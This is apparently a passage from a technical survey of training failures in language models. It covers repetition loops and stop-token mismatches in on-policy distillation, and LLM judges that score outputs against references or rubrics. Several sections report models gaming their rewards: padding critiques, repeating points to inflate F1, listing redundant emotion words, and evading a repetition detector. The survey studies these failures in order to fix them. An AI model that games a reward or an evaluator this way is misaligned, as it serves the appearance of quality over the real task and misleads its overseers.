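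The 4- to 9-fold ratio is hard to interpret, however. If the program scores tokens with the same probabilities it used to sample them, the average reward over all the student's tokens can't be positive, so repeated and ordinary tokens can't both have positive averages. If both averages were negative, a 4 to 9 times larger average for repeated tokens would mean a heavier penalty for repetition, but Luo and colleagues clearly mean that repeated tokens scored better. The direction of the difference is more informative here than its exact size.

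Larger students can fail in a similar way. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports sharp increases in length, truncation and repetition in two of them, Intern-S2-Preview and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Intern-S2-Preview still improved slightly at its tasks during these increases, so a rising test score doesn't rule out the problem.

### Mixing in reference answers

Luo and colleagues' remedy has two parts. First, for every problem, the training batch includes a complete, correct solution by the model DeepSeek-R1 alongside the student's own attempts, and the student learns from that solution by ordinary supervised training. So part of each update comes from text that ends, however bad the student's own text becomes. Second, a penalty for moving away from the starting student's probabilities limits how far a run of bad updates can change the student.

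The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher:

| Training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, on all 46,000 solutions | 31.9% | 44.1% |
| Supervised, then on-policy distillation | 28.9% | 43.8% |
| The same, with both remedies | 36.1% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.2% is in percentage points and is for the smaller student, whose accuracy rose from 28.9% to 36.1%. The larger student gained 3.8 points. Part of the gain could come from extra worked solutions, since the remedy includes 13,000 that plain distillation leaves out. But supervised training on all 46,000 solutions gave lower accuracy for both students, so the extra solutions alone don't explain the gain.

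With the other teacher, the 1.5B student scored 28.0% after plain distillation, 29.7% with the penalty added, and 35.7% with both the penalty and the reference solutions. Most of the improvement came when the solutions were added. No run used the solutions without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty is still necessary. Even with both remedies, truncation and repetition rose gradually near the end of training with this teacher, though much later and less than before.

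### Loops at the top of the ranking

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the teacher as an implicit reward model. Nobody trained it to judge answers, but its log-probabilities work as scores, and training makes the student produce more high-scoring text. On this view, a teacher can write good answers and still score a student's answers unreliably.

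They compared a successful pair of models with one that fails. In the successful pair, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by further training the same model that served as the student. In the failing pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not had any supervised training on worked solutions for this purpose. Both runs lasted 100 rounds. The results are for competition problems from AIME 2024 to 2026, and lengths are in tokens:

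| Pair and model | Accuracy | Average length | Truncated | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL: teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| JustRL: student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| JustRL: student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3: teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3: student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3: student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

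The Qwen3 student became slightly more accurate, but nearly every response reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Its teacher reached the limit on only 2.1% of responses and never repeated itself severely. The loss levelled off as smoothly as in the successful run, so the training curves did not show the problem.

The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues took answers from the untrained students, ranked them by average reward per token and divided them into tenths. With JustRL as the teacher, higher-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct, and none was severely repetitive. With Qwen3-4B, higher-ranked answers were longer and more repetitive, and almost none in the top tenth were correct. One answer in the top tenth consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated 2,043 times.

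Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average reward of −0.3, for a total of −30. If the student then adds 900 repeated tokens at −0.004 each, the total falls to −33.6, but the average rises to about −0.034. The average rises because both models predict the repeated text easily, so each added token receives almost no penalty.

Mismatched stop tokens may also have contributed. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that these two models tend to use different ones. An answer that ends with the student's stop token would then receive a penalty that an endless loop avoids.

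Cui and colleagues argue that distillation mostly changes how often a student writes things it could already write. In two successful runs, one of them JustRL, they looked for AIME problems that only the trained student could solve. They found none once the untrained student had been given enough attempts and people had checked the solutions. Only the untrained student got extra attempts, which biases the comparison towards their conclusion. Still, their claim also fits the failing run, where 4.2% of the untrained student's answers already contained loops and training made them common.

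### Keeping loops out of the updates

If training amplifies whatever the student samples, one remedy is to ignore the bad samples. Cui and colleagues excluded every truncated answer from the update. Loops still built up at first, much as in the original run, but the masked run then recovered. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose by 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still counted. With two larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, masking added 0.51 and 2.58 points.

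Masking by length alone also discards sound reasoning that needs more than 8,192 tokens, and it keeps loops that end before the limit. For example, one of the repetitive answers that Cui and colleagues print stopped by itself after 6,465 tokens.

The best result came from a student that had already had supervised training on worked solutions. It never developed the loops and reached 16.38%, 6.22 points above the original run. This student was stronger to begin with, so avoiding the collapse can explain only part of the difference.

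Luo and colleagues' students also had supervised training first, and all three pairs still collapsed. The amount of training may matter. Their students saw 33,000 worked solutions, whereas Thinking Machines Lab used 400,000 before its own distillation run. Hong, Motwani and colleagues also found in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that on-policy distillation alone could make a student's text worse, but could bring large gains after enough training on the teacher's text. That training helped even when it hardly changed accuracy at the time, so a test score before distillation is a poor guide to whether a student is ready.

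Other remedies cut responses short. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stops a response once the teacher and student have agreed closely for long enough, since further agreement teaches the student little. *Less is More* (2026) keeps only the first part of every response. In its tests, the teacher became less accurate as it continued from longer stretches of student text, and after about 300 tokens it did no better than the student. Training on the first 50 to 200 tokens gave higher accuracy than training on full responses. A short response also leaves little room for a loop to form.

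Yu and colleagues tested how much the student learns from tokens on which the models already agree. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, and averaged results over nine benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 13,465 |
| All tokens | 6.9% | 22,395 |
| The 60% with the closest agreement | 7.2% | 12,702 |
| The 20% with the greatest disagreement | 14.6% | 29,655 |
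| Full method | 20.3% | 7,294 |

Training only where the models disagreed doubled accuracy but made responses longer still, so leaving out easily predicted tokens isn't enough to stop the repetition. The full method also limits the largest penalties and directly teaches the student tokens that the teacher favours but the student rarely writes. Ordinary on-policy distillation almost never teaches these tokens, because it scores only tokens the student has sampled, and their median probability under the student was about 1 in 5,000.

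The most direct approach is to train against the loops. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) collects repetitive passages from the student's responses before training. During training, it shows the student each passage with the text that preceded it and lowers the probability of continuing in the same way. This adds a penalty for repetition that is missing from the teacher's score once a loop has started.

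### How repetition spreads without planning

A robot that circles for reward and a student that repeats a phrase learn similar habits in different ways. In the three-state task, the agent takes the unrewarded step back because it gets credit for the reward on the next step. With a discount factor of zero, a student's first repetition gets no credit for the easily predicted tokens that follow. In the "I hope it is correct" example, the first repetition earns −1.10, and later rewards do not offset it.

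The token rewards therefore better explain why a loop continues than why it starts. At the beginning of a loop, the reward penalises another copy and favours stopping. This reverses once there are several copies.

Hong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how this starts. A language model uses the same parameters after every prefix, so an update that changes its predictions after one prefix also changes them after prefixes that weren't in the training batch. If a student learns not to stop in the middle of a loop, it may also become less likely to stop after an ordinary solution. It then writes more text in which a new loop can begin, and the teacher scores that text too. Hong and colleagues show mathematically how such effects spread through shared parameters, and describe students whose agreement with the teacher improves on the scored tokens while their responses as a whole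 get worse.

Length might also help repetition to spread, since a loop of 8,000 tokens provides 20 times as many scored tokens as a 400-token solution. But it can't be the main cause in Cui and colleagues' failed run, because they averaged over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so a long response counted no more than a short one. Instead, the share of responses that contained loops grew.

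Giving tokens credit for later rewards would remove one source of the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that continuing a response exposes the student to further disagreement with the teacher, and that updates based only on immediate rewards ignore this. Such updates are therefore biased towards continuing, compared with updates that account for later disagreement.

Taking later rewards into account might still not break an established loop. After 16 copies in the example, the student has a 2% chance of stopping each time, so if it continues, it will face the same choice about 50 more times. At an average reward of −0.004 each, those choices total about −0.2, compared with −0.69 for stopping at once, so the student would still do better to keep repeating. Later rewards would have to discourage repetition earlier, while the teacher's probabilities still favoured stopping.

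## Students that lose the ability to stop

A language model ends a response by writing a stop token, which it samples like any other token. Once a student is in a loop, the teacher's score can penalise the stop token. Some students get the same penalty straight after a complete, correct answer, where the teacher would also stop but with a different token.

### Two tokens for one decision

Base models, which have only learned to predict text from documents, usually end their output with an end-of-text token, while models trained further for conversation often use an end-of-turn token. Yang and colleagues studied what happens when a conversational model teaches a base model. Their main student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its teacher was Qwen3-4B, the same pair as in Cui and colleagues' failed run. Both models have both tokens in their vocabulary, but the reward compares the two models' probabilities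 only for the exact token the student wrote.

Suppose the student has just finished an answer. The teacher's probabilities below are invented, while the student's are close to those that Yang and colleagues measured early in training:

| | End-of-text token | End-of-turn token | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.80 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.20 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.05 |
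| Reward if the student writes it | −6.7 | 25.3 | −1.4 |

The teacher's two stop tokens have a combined probability of 0.95, so a sensible update would make the student more likely to stop. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) gives the formula for one update. If the student writes a token that had probability p and receives reward A, that token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) changes by ηA(1 − p), where η is the step size. The logit of every other token changes by −ηA times that token's probability.

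If the student writes the end-of-text token and η is 0.1, that token's logit falls by 0.13 and the logit for continuing rises by 0.13. The probability of the end-of-text token drops from 0.80 to 0.75, and nearly all of the difference goes to continuing. The probability of the end-of-turn token stays at about 10⁻¹¹. If the student continues instead, the penalty for continuing raises the probability of the end-of-text token to 0.83. But the student writes the end-of-text token four times as often as it continues, so that token's average probability after one update is 0.77.

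As long as the student never writes the end-of-turn token, repeated updates push it towards the teacher's odds between the options it does use, which are 0.001 for stopping another way to 0.05 for continuing. The student would end up stopping 2% of the time where the teacher would stop 95% of the time. It would get a reward of 25.3 for writing the end-of-turn token, but would write it only about once in 100 billion answers, and Yang and colleagues' training run had 12,800 responses.

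### The collapse in Qwen3

In that run, the probability the student gave its own stop token fell from about 0.8 to near zero, and many responses grew to the limit of 7,168 tokens. On one competition problem, a trained student reached the correct answer after 1,094 tokens and then wrote another 7,098, including 704 copies of the block that contained its final answer.

The fall from 0.8 probably overstates how much the student changed at a given point in a text. Yang and colleagues measured the probability at the last position of each response, including responses that hit the limit. As more responses did, more of the measurements came from the middle of a loop, where even the untrained student might not have stopped.

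Zhang and colleagues found the same collapse with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. It disappeared when they either aligned the two stop tokens or left stop tokens out of the update. With another teacher, JustRL-1.5B, the student's stop token had a reward of −22.5 in one batch, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about 6 billion times lower than the student did. Such a large penalty also affects predictions at other positions through the shared parameters. Among 200 positions they examined, the stop token's position accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another.

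They add that a mismatch does this much damage only when the teacher puts almost all its probability on a token that the response needs but the student can't produce. Their remedy teaches such tokens directly. When the student gives too little probability to the teacher's top candidates, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for 16 tokens, whether or not it sampled them. In the example above, this would raise the end-of-turn token's logit by about 0.09 per update, rather than less than a billionth. For base students of three sizes, the remedy raised average accuracy on four sets of math problems by 1.7 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

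### Four fixes

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of handling the two tokens. The last column gives the reward for the student's end-of-text token in the example:

| Fix | What it changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Longer stop list | The decoder also ends a response at an end-of-turn token | −6.7 |
| 2. Mapped teacher | The teacher's whole stopping probability counts as end-of-text | 0.17 |
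| 3. One stop action | Each model's stop tokens count together as a single action | 0.17 |
| 4. One stop token | As in fix 2, and the student can no longer sample end-of-turn | 0.17 |

The first fix, adding the end-of-turn token to the decoder's list of stop tokens, left the growth in length almost unchanged. The decoder samples tokens and ends the response when a stop token appears, so the fix has no effect if the student never writes the end-of-turn token. The student also still gets the full penalty for the token it does write.

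The other three fixes compare the student's stopping probability of 0.80 with the teacher's 0.95, so stopping earns a small positive reward. With the same step size as before, one update raises the student's average probability of stopping from 0.80 to 0.81, and repeated updates push it towards 0.95. In training, all three worked about equally well on Qwen3. Response lengths and the share of truncated responses stayed much closer to the teacher's, and the student's stopping probability no longer collapsed.

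Fixes 2 and 4 require a programmer to choose one token to stand for stopping, whereas fix 3 only requires a list of the tokens that end a response. Yang and colleagues therefore used fix 3 for other model families.

The idea has precedents. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had already warned that a reward based on one token confuses real disagreement with a difference in special tokens, and *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mapped both models' stop tokens to one shared event. But the result for fix 1 matters in practice because *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets a Qwen3 base student stop on either token and describes this as giving both models the same convention. Changing only the stop list would leave the mismatch in the reward.

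The list itself can also be wrong. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes a teacher, GLM-Z1-9B, whose settings specify a stop token that it doesn't write. It instead ends its replies with the marker that opens the user's next turn, so that marker is its real stop token. The paper's method gathers the teacher's stop tokens from three sources and adds up their probabilities.

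### Llama and Gemma

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, each time using the conversational version to teach the base version. Without a correction, the student's total stopping probability fell to near zero in both families.

Gemma's base and conversational models declare the same two stop tokens, so the first fix would change nothing, and comparing their settings would reveal no problem. But the base model puts most of its stopping probability on one token, and the conversational model on the other.

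Treating the stop tokens as one action shortened responses in all three model families. Qwen3 recovered its stopping probability quickly, Llama and Gemma only later in training. Qwen3 and Gemma came fairly close to their teachers' response lengths, but Llama's responses remained noticeably longer than its teacher's. The Gemma student still used its own stop token after it had recovered, so a student can learn when to stop without adopting the teacher's stop token.

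Better stopping did not reliably improve mathematics scores. Llama scored near zero with and without the correction. A student that writes the right answer before it starts to loop may also lose few marks, depending on the grader. One of the study's two graders checks only the last 300 characters of a response, so it can miss the answer if a long continuation follows.

### Compared with zero reward after the end

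In the three-state task, the agent puts off the goal because finishing forfeits the rewards it could still collect. A student with mismatched stop tokens, by contrast, gets no credit for later rewards, so it gives up nothing by finishing, but finishing itself earns a reward of −6.7.

A learned reward for the absorbing state would not help this student, because it would arrive after the stop token, and later rewards don't count. If they did, the usual reward of zero would already favour stopping, since the student's token rewards are negative on average.

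Both corrections allow endings to be compared. The learned absorbing-state reward does this through the discriminator, and the third fix does it by giving the student and the teacher a shared stop action. Both can also merge endings that should stay separate, as the absorbing state did with the right and wrong doors in GoToDoor. In a conversation, one special token may end a reply while another hands control to a software tool. Yang and colleagues tested only single replies to mathematics problems, and they warn that treating such tokens as equivalent could disrupt longer interactions.

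### Late growth in K2-Horizon

Yang and colleagues could study students from different stages of training because the developers of K2-Horizon-7B released versions from each stage. The final version was always the teacher. Students from the middle stage and the later supervised fine-tuning stage already gave the teacher's stop token substantial probability. They kept stopping normally, and the correction made little difference.

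The student that had only been pretrained favoured a different stop token from the teacher's but sometimes wrote the teacher's. It learned to use the teacher's token even without a correction, as the explanation predicts for a token the student can already sample.

Later in the same run, responses grew longer again. The probabilities of both stop tokens approached zero, and almost every response reached the length limit. Counting the two tokens as one action made this second collapse more gradual but did not prevent it, so a mismatch between tokens can't be the whole cause. This run lasted 400 steps, while the runs with the more advanced students lasted only 200, so they don't show whether those students would also have collapsed later.

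Yang and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible contributor is the bias towards continuing that arises when each token gets credit only for its own reward. They calculate how much upward push on the stop action's logit is missing as a result:

p · C,

where p is the student's probability of stopping and C is the average disagreement still to come, counted as zero when the student stops. For example, if the student stops half the time and would otherwise meet a total disagreement of 4, C is 2 and the missing push is 1.

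This could help explain why responses grew for a while in every family even after the correction. It explains less about a student that almost never stops anymore. The missing push shrinks along with p, so restoring it at that point would do little to make the student stop again.

### When the teacher would write more

Aligned tokens don't help if the teacher really would continue. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as its teacher. In interleaved distillation, the student begins a response, the teacher adds a paragraph and the student continues from there.

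They took 47 points where the untrained student had ended a response on its own and added up each model's probabilities for both stop tokens. The student's median probability of stopping was 0.991 and the teacher's was 0.002. At these medians, stopping would earn about −6.2 even if the two tokens counted as one action. The teacher does stop reliably at the end of its own answers, but those averaged 2,440 tokens on these problems. It apparently gives stopping a low probability because the student's answers resemble unfinished ones.

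Training then destroyed the student's ability to stop. At the same 47 points, its median stopping probability fell to 0.32 after 8 updates and to zero after 16. This is cleaner evidence than Yang and colleagues' measurement, because the texts stayed the same. Students that trained only on their own text collapsed as well, so the teacher's paragraphs did not cause this. In most of the overlong responses, the student corrected itself endlessly without repeating itself exactly, so a test for repeated text could miss them.

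Low numerical precision can hide the damage. Chen and colleagues ran most of their evaluations in BF16, a number format with few digits, which rounded away most of the small changes that four updates had made to the student's parameters. In BF16, between 11 and 18 of 128 responses from each trained model reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. In full precision, 76 to 92 responses from the same models reached it, compared with 9 for the untrained student.

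They also tried a teacher that writes shorter answers, with 100 training steps for each teacher:

| Teacher | Teacher's stopping probability | Truncated, of 256 | Correct, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 8 | 120 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.002 | 59 | 132 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.967 | 21 | 119 |

The second teacher, Qwen3-4B, caused much less truncation, but the gain in accuracy disappeared too. This teacher is also weaker at mathematics in the mode they used, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shorter answers from the effect of a weaker teacher. Each row with a teacher comes from a single run.

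Stopping sooner isn't always better. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that can also read the reference solution. The two models start with the same behavior, but they differed more about when to stop as training went on. The researchers took 93 wrong answers that were shorter than the teacher's correct ones, removed the stop token and let the teacher continue. The teacher reached the right answer in 34 cases.

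Their remedy combines the stop tokens, as Yang and colleagues' third fix does, and trains the student to match the teacher's choice between stopping and continuing. For the smallest model, this alone raised accuracy from 22.99% to 26.34% and lowered the share of truncated responses from 7.55% to 6.46%.

### Leaving stop tokens out of the update

A simpler remedy is to ignore the teacher's score on special tokens. *SimpleOPD* tested this with SU-01, a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, and students limited to 32,000 or fewer during training. It masked the tokens that close the reasoning and end the turn, so the teacher's score could no longer penalise them directly. For Intern-S2-Preview, masking reduced truncation at first, but it rose sharply again later in training.

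Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they masked only the last position of each response. The student's stopping probability fell more slowly, to 0.74 after 8 updates, but reached 0.001 after 16. In a separate attempt, they also trained the student to keep writing the stop token wherever it had ended a response. Its stopping probability at those points stayed above 0.999. None of 128 test responses reached the limit after 25 steps, but 27 did after 50, because the student reached its usual endings less often, though it still stopped when it did.

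Masking the stop tokens was enough in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the student and teacher differed mainly on those tokens. But a teacher that favours longer answers also rewards phrases that lead to more text, and masking the stop token doesn't remove those rewards.

*SimpleOPD* had more success with a penalty for moving away from the starting student's probabilities, which brought truncation to nearly zero. On ProofBench, a test of mathematical proofs, Intern-S2-Preview's score rose from 21.7 to 38.1 with masking, to 38.5 with the penalty and to 44.5 with both. A similar penalty with the same coefficient, 0.5, had no visible effect when Chen and colleagues tried it. Their distillation loss compares the models over the whole vocabulary and is much larger, so the same coefficient gave the penalty far less weight. At the first step, the penalty's gradient was 1.4% as large as the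 distillation loss's.

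## Judges that compare an output with a reference text

A judge is a language model that scores another model's output. It reads the finished text, whereas a teacher's probabilities score a student's text one token at a time. Some training programs also give the judge a reference, such as a person's answer to the same question, and reward the model for matching it. The model gets one score per output, as it does from a discriminator that compares whole answers, so extra sentences don't automatically earn more. But judges often set that score by counting the points the output shares with the reference, so a model may raise its reward by including more points for the judge to count.

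### Turning similarity into a number

Suppose a person has compared two answers and given four reasons for preferring one of them. A model writes its own comparison, and the judge lists the points in both texts and looks for matches. It can then calculate three scores:

- **Recall** is the share of the person's points that the model also makes.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's points that match one of the person's.
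- **F1** balances the two. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If each match pairs one point from each text, F1 simplifies to

2m/(g + r),

where m is the number of matches, g the number of points in the model's text and r the number in the reference. Say the model makes four points and two of them match. The table shows what happens if it adds eight more:

| Model's text | Recall | Precision | F1 |
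|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, two matching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight more points, none matching | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Eight more points, one matching | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Extra points in an output never lower recall, so if recall is the only measure, a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. F1 falls in both cases because precision falls.

F1 still rewards some guessing. Adding a point that has probability p of matching changes the expected F1 from 2m/(g + r) to 2(m + p)/(g + r + 1). This is an increase whenever p is greater than m/(g + r), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.5, a point with a one-in-three chance of matching is worth adding. The threshold falls as the current F1 falls, so a model whose output matches the reference poorly can raise its expected score with less likely guesses.

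A judge can also give an overall grade without counting anything. The model then has no formula to exploit, but it can still exploit any biases in the judge's grading.

### Rewarding critiques that resemble a person's

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judge models that read a question and two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. The usual training rewards only the right pick, but with two options a model can often pick correctly for bad reasons. Among correct picks, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

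They therefore used critiques that people had written as references, with another language model, GPT-5-mini, to measure the similarity. The reward in their published method is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer
- 1 + λ if it also writes a critique whose F1 with the person's is above 0.5.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues call the reward for the critique the process reward and the reward for the pick the outcome reward.

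To choose a similarity score, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked how often each score matched the labels. Without a reference, GPT-5-mini's scores matched on 24 of the 49, about the same as chance. With a reference, they matched on 42 when the model calculated F1 from the main points of the critique and the reference. The best result, 46 of 49, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro calculating recall over all points.

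Recall was also the first score to fail in training. The models learned to write too many critiques, which raised their reward but lowered their accuracy on benchmarks. The test on 49 critiques could hardly have revealed this, because it measured how well a score rates existing critiques, not what a model writes when trained to raise that score.

After Wang and colleagues switched to F1, a different problem appeared late in long training runs. Models wrote the same critique over and over, their responses became excessively long, the process reward rose "unreasonably" and the outcome reward fell. The paper describes these changes only in words, so the size of the effect is unknown.

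### How a repeated point can raise precision

Whether repetition pays depends on how the judge counts duplicates. Take the model that made four points, two of them matching, and suppose it repeats one of the matching points four more times:

| How the judge treats the copies | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy counts as another match | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Copies count as one point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
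| Each copy counts as an unmatched point | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If copies count as matches, adding them raises precision even though the critique covers no more of the reference. Under the published reward, a single copy would raise precision to 3/5 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.55, just above the threshold, so the process reward would go from zero to its full value.

Wang and colleagues eventually instructed GPT-5-mini to count only unique points and to match each one at most once. A judge that followed these instructions exactly would treat copies as in the second row, and repetition would earn nothing. Wang and colleagues don't say whether an earlier version of the instructions lacked these rules or the judge miscounted.

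Another possible cause is a network called MetaRM. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with a human critique. For the rest, MetaRM predicted the reward without counting any points, and the long runs used both methods. Wang and colleagues retrain MetaRM at every step on new critiques for which a reference exists, much as GAIL retrains its discriminator. When they left it fixed, its accuracy declined as the models' critiques changed.

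The outcome reward can fall while the total reward rises, even though a critique earns nothing unless the pick is right. Suppose λ is 1, and a model picks correctly 70% of the time and writes a matching critique in 40% of those cases. Its average reward is 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98. If repetition raises the share of matching critiques to 90%, the average rises to about 1.05 even if accuracy drops to 55%.

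Withholding the process reward after wrong picks does seem to help a little. The full method's accuracy averages 0.634 over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.628 without this rule and 0.616 without any process reward. (The paper prints an average of 0.648 for the full method, but its seven scores don't add up to that.)

### Checking for repeats first

The remedy was to instruct the judge to check, before counting anything, whether the critique makes the same point several times. If it does, recall, precision and F1 are all set to zero, so a model that repeats itself also loses credit for its good points.

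This removes the incentive to repeat as long as the judge detects the repetition. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models evaded a repetition detector by repeating themselves in ways it missed. A language model should be better than a simple detector at recognising a reworded point, but Wang and colleagues do not report repetition rates from before or after the change.

The 0.5 threshold also allows milder padding. F1 limits how much a model can add, which recall does not, but a critique that covers all r points in the reference still scores above 0.5 if it makes fewer than 3r points in total. With four points in the reference, the model can add seven irrelevant ones and still receive the full process reward. The limit is tighter when the person has identified a fatal error, because the judge then counts that error as the only point in the reference. A critique that names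 the error can make only one other point and still receive the full reward.

### Emotion words that cost nothing to add

Removing duplicates before scoring doesn't always stop padding. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a short video. The model can list any words, and the reward compares its list with labels chosen by human annotators.

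Different words can name the same emotion, so the program merges them before it calculates F1. It first reduces "happier" and "happiness" to "happy", then merges in synonyms such as "joyful". Finally, it groups words using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions under broader ones. It does this with five wheels and averages the results. The program also removes exact duplicates, so repeating a word does not raise the score.

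The merging also lets a model add near-synonyms without lowering its precision, such as "joyful" after "happy". A word that belongs to a different group on one of the wheels might produce a new match. The model learned to write long lists full of redundant emotion words.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model lists more words (n) than the annotators did (m). The factors in the table are for a clip with three human labels, and the last column gives the score on 532 test clips:

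| Penalty | Factor | Six words | Twelve words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| Loose | log m / log n | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| Medium | m/n | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| Strict | 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |

The penalties count words before any merging, so the model can no longer add synonyms without penalty. Lian and colleagues report that all three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though they don't give average list lengths. The strict penalty also made the reward deteriorate, so they recommend the other two. The penalties lowered the test score by at most 0.8 points, which is small compared with the gain from reinforcement learning over the earlier AffectGPT model, which scored 62.52.

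The model without a penalty scores highest because the test uses the same metric as the reward, and that metric doesn't recognize synonyms. Someone who looked only at the test score would choose this model even though it pads its lists.

The loose penalty is harsher than the strict one when the annotators gave a clip only one label. In that case log m is zero, so a second word reduces the reward to zero, while the strict penalty would halve it.

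The model trained with the loose penalty still tended to name too many specific emotions when a clip only needed a positive or negative label. It scored slightly below AffectGPT on all four tests of this kind, for example 79.39 against 81.30 on MOSI. Lian and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to the extra words and partly to the difference between naming emotions and judging whether they are positive.

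*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group, reports the same exploit and nearly all the same figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

### Stories graded against a rubric

Creative writing rarely has a single reference text, so some programs give the judge a list of criteria, called a rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used 13 criteria, such as plot, dialogue and originality, to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories.

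In the baseline, the judge gave each story one grade for the whole rubric. The grade climbed almost to its maximum during training, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories levelled off early, at roughly 55% to 65%. A repetition score, based on how often stories reuse short sequences of words, rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58. Some stories also contained stray symbols or non-English words.

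None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition. The closest is whether the prose has rhythm, clarity and control, and one criterion has little influence on an overall grade. Using a standard model of how judges compare texts, Motwani and colleagues show that a verdict on K equally weighted criteria carries only about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a verdict on that criterion alone, or about 1/169 for 13 such criteria.

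Their own method makes two changes:

1. The judge compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against other stories written for the same prompt.
2. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest always gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

Stories from this method had a repetition score of 7.52, lower than before training. Human annotators preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time.

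The judge was a frozen copy of the original model throughout 1,300 steps. Frozen discriminators in GAD and PARED led to runaway length, and the changing criteria may explain why this judge did not. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, stories kept improving on it, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. The new method adds a criterion at about that point. A limit of 1,024 tokens also kept stories from growing indefinitely.

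The repetition figures support only a modest conclusion. Repetition rose 18% under the baseline, but Motwani and colleagues don't estimate how much that would vary between runs. They also don't report repetition separately for the paired comparisons and the changing criteria, so either could be responsible for the fall.

### Preferences for length and style

Judges that give overall grades often favour longer answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes length as one of the best-documented ways to exploit a reward model. It cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that reward correlates strongly with length, and Dubois and colleagues, who observed that outputs tend to get longer during reinforcement learning.

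Length is easy to measure, but controlling it may only move the problem. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to write conversational replies with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. The models found several ways to raise their scores:

- very long replies
- needless confirmation of details from the conversation
- superfluous clarifying questions
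- several alternative replies in brackets
- word-for-word copies of recent turns.

Like the long lists of emotion words, the alternatives in brackets put several guesses into one output. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, and the researchers added a reward based on length, but this led to other exploits.

The tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, which suggests that a stronger judge would be harder to fool. But the researchers didn't train a model against that judge, because of the cost. Such a model might have learned to exploit different weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues' models learned to exploit the weakness in recall.

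Training a judge on people's critiques may make it favour long responses less. Wang and colleagues trained two models for 100 steps each, one using a judge trained on critiques and the other using a judge trained only on right and wrong picks. The first model wrote shorter responses and won 52% of direct comparisons to the second model's 39%. The first judge may still favour length to some degree, since the comparison only shows that the other judge led to longer responses.

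Models can also settle into a fixed style, and a reference can counteract this. Wang and colleagues found 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in critiques written by models trained with human critiques, compared with 1,633 in those written by models trained on picks alone. The latter relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

### Would a judged agent loop across turns?

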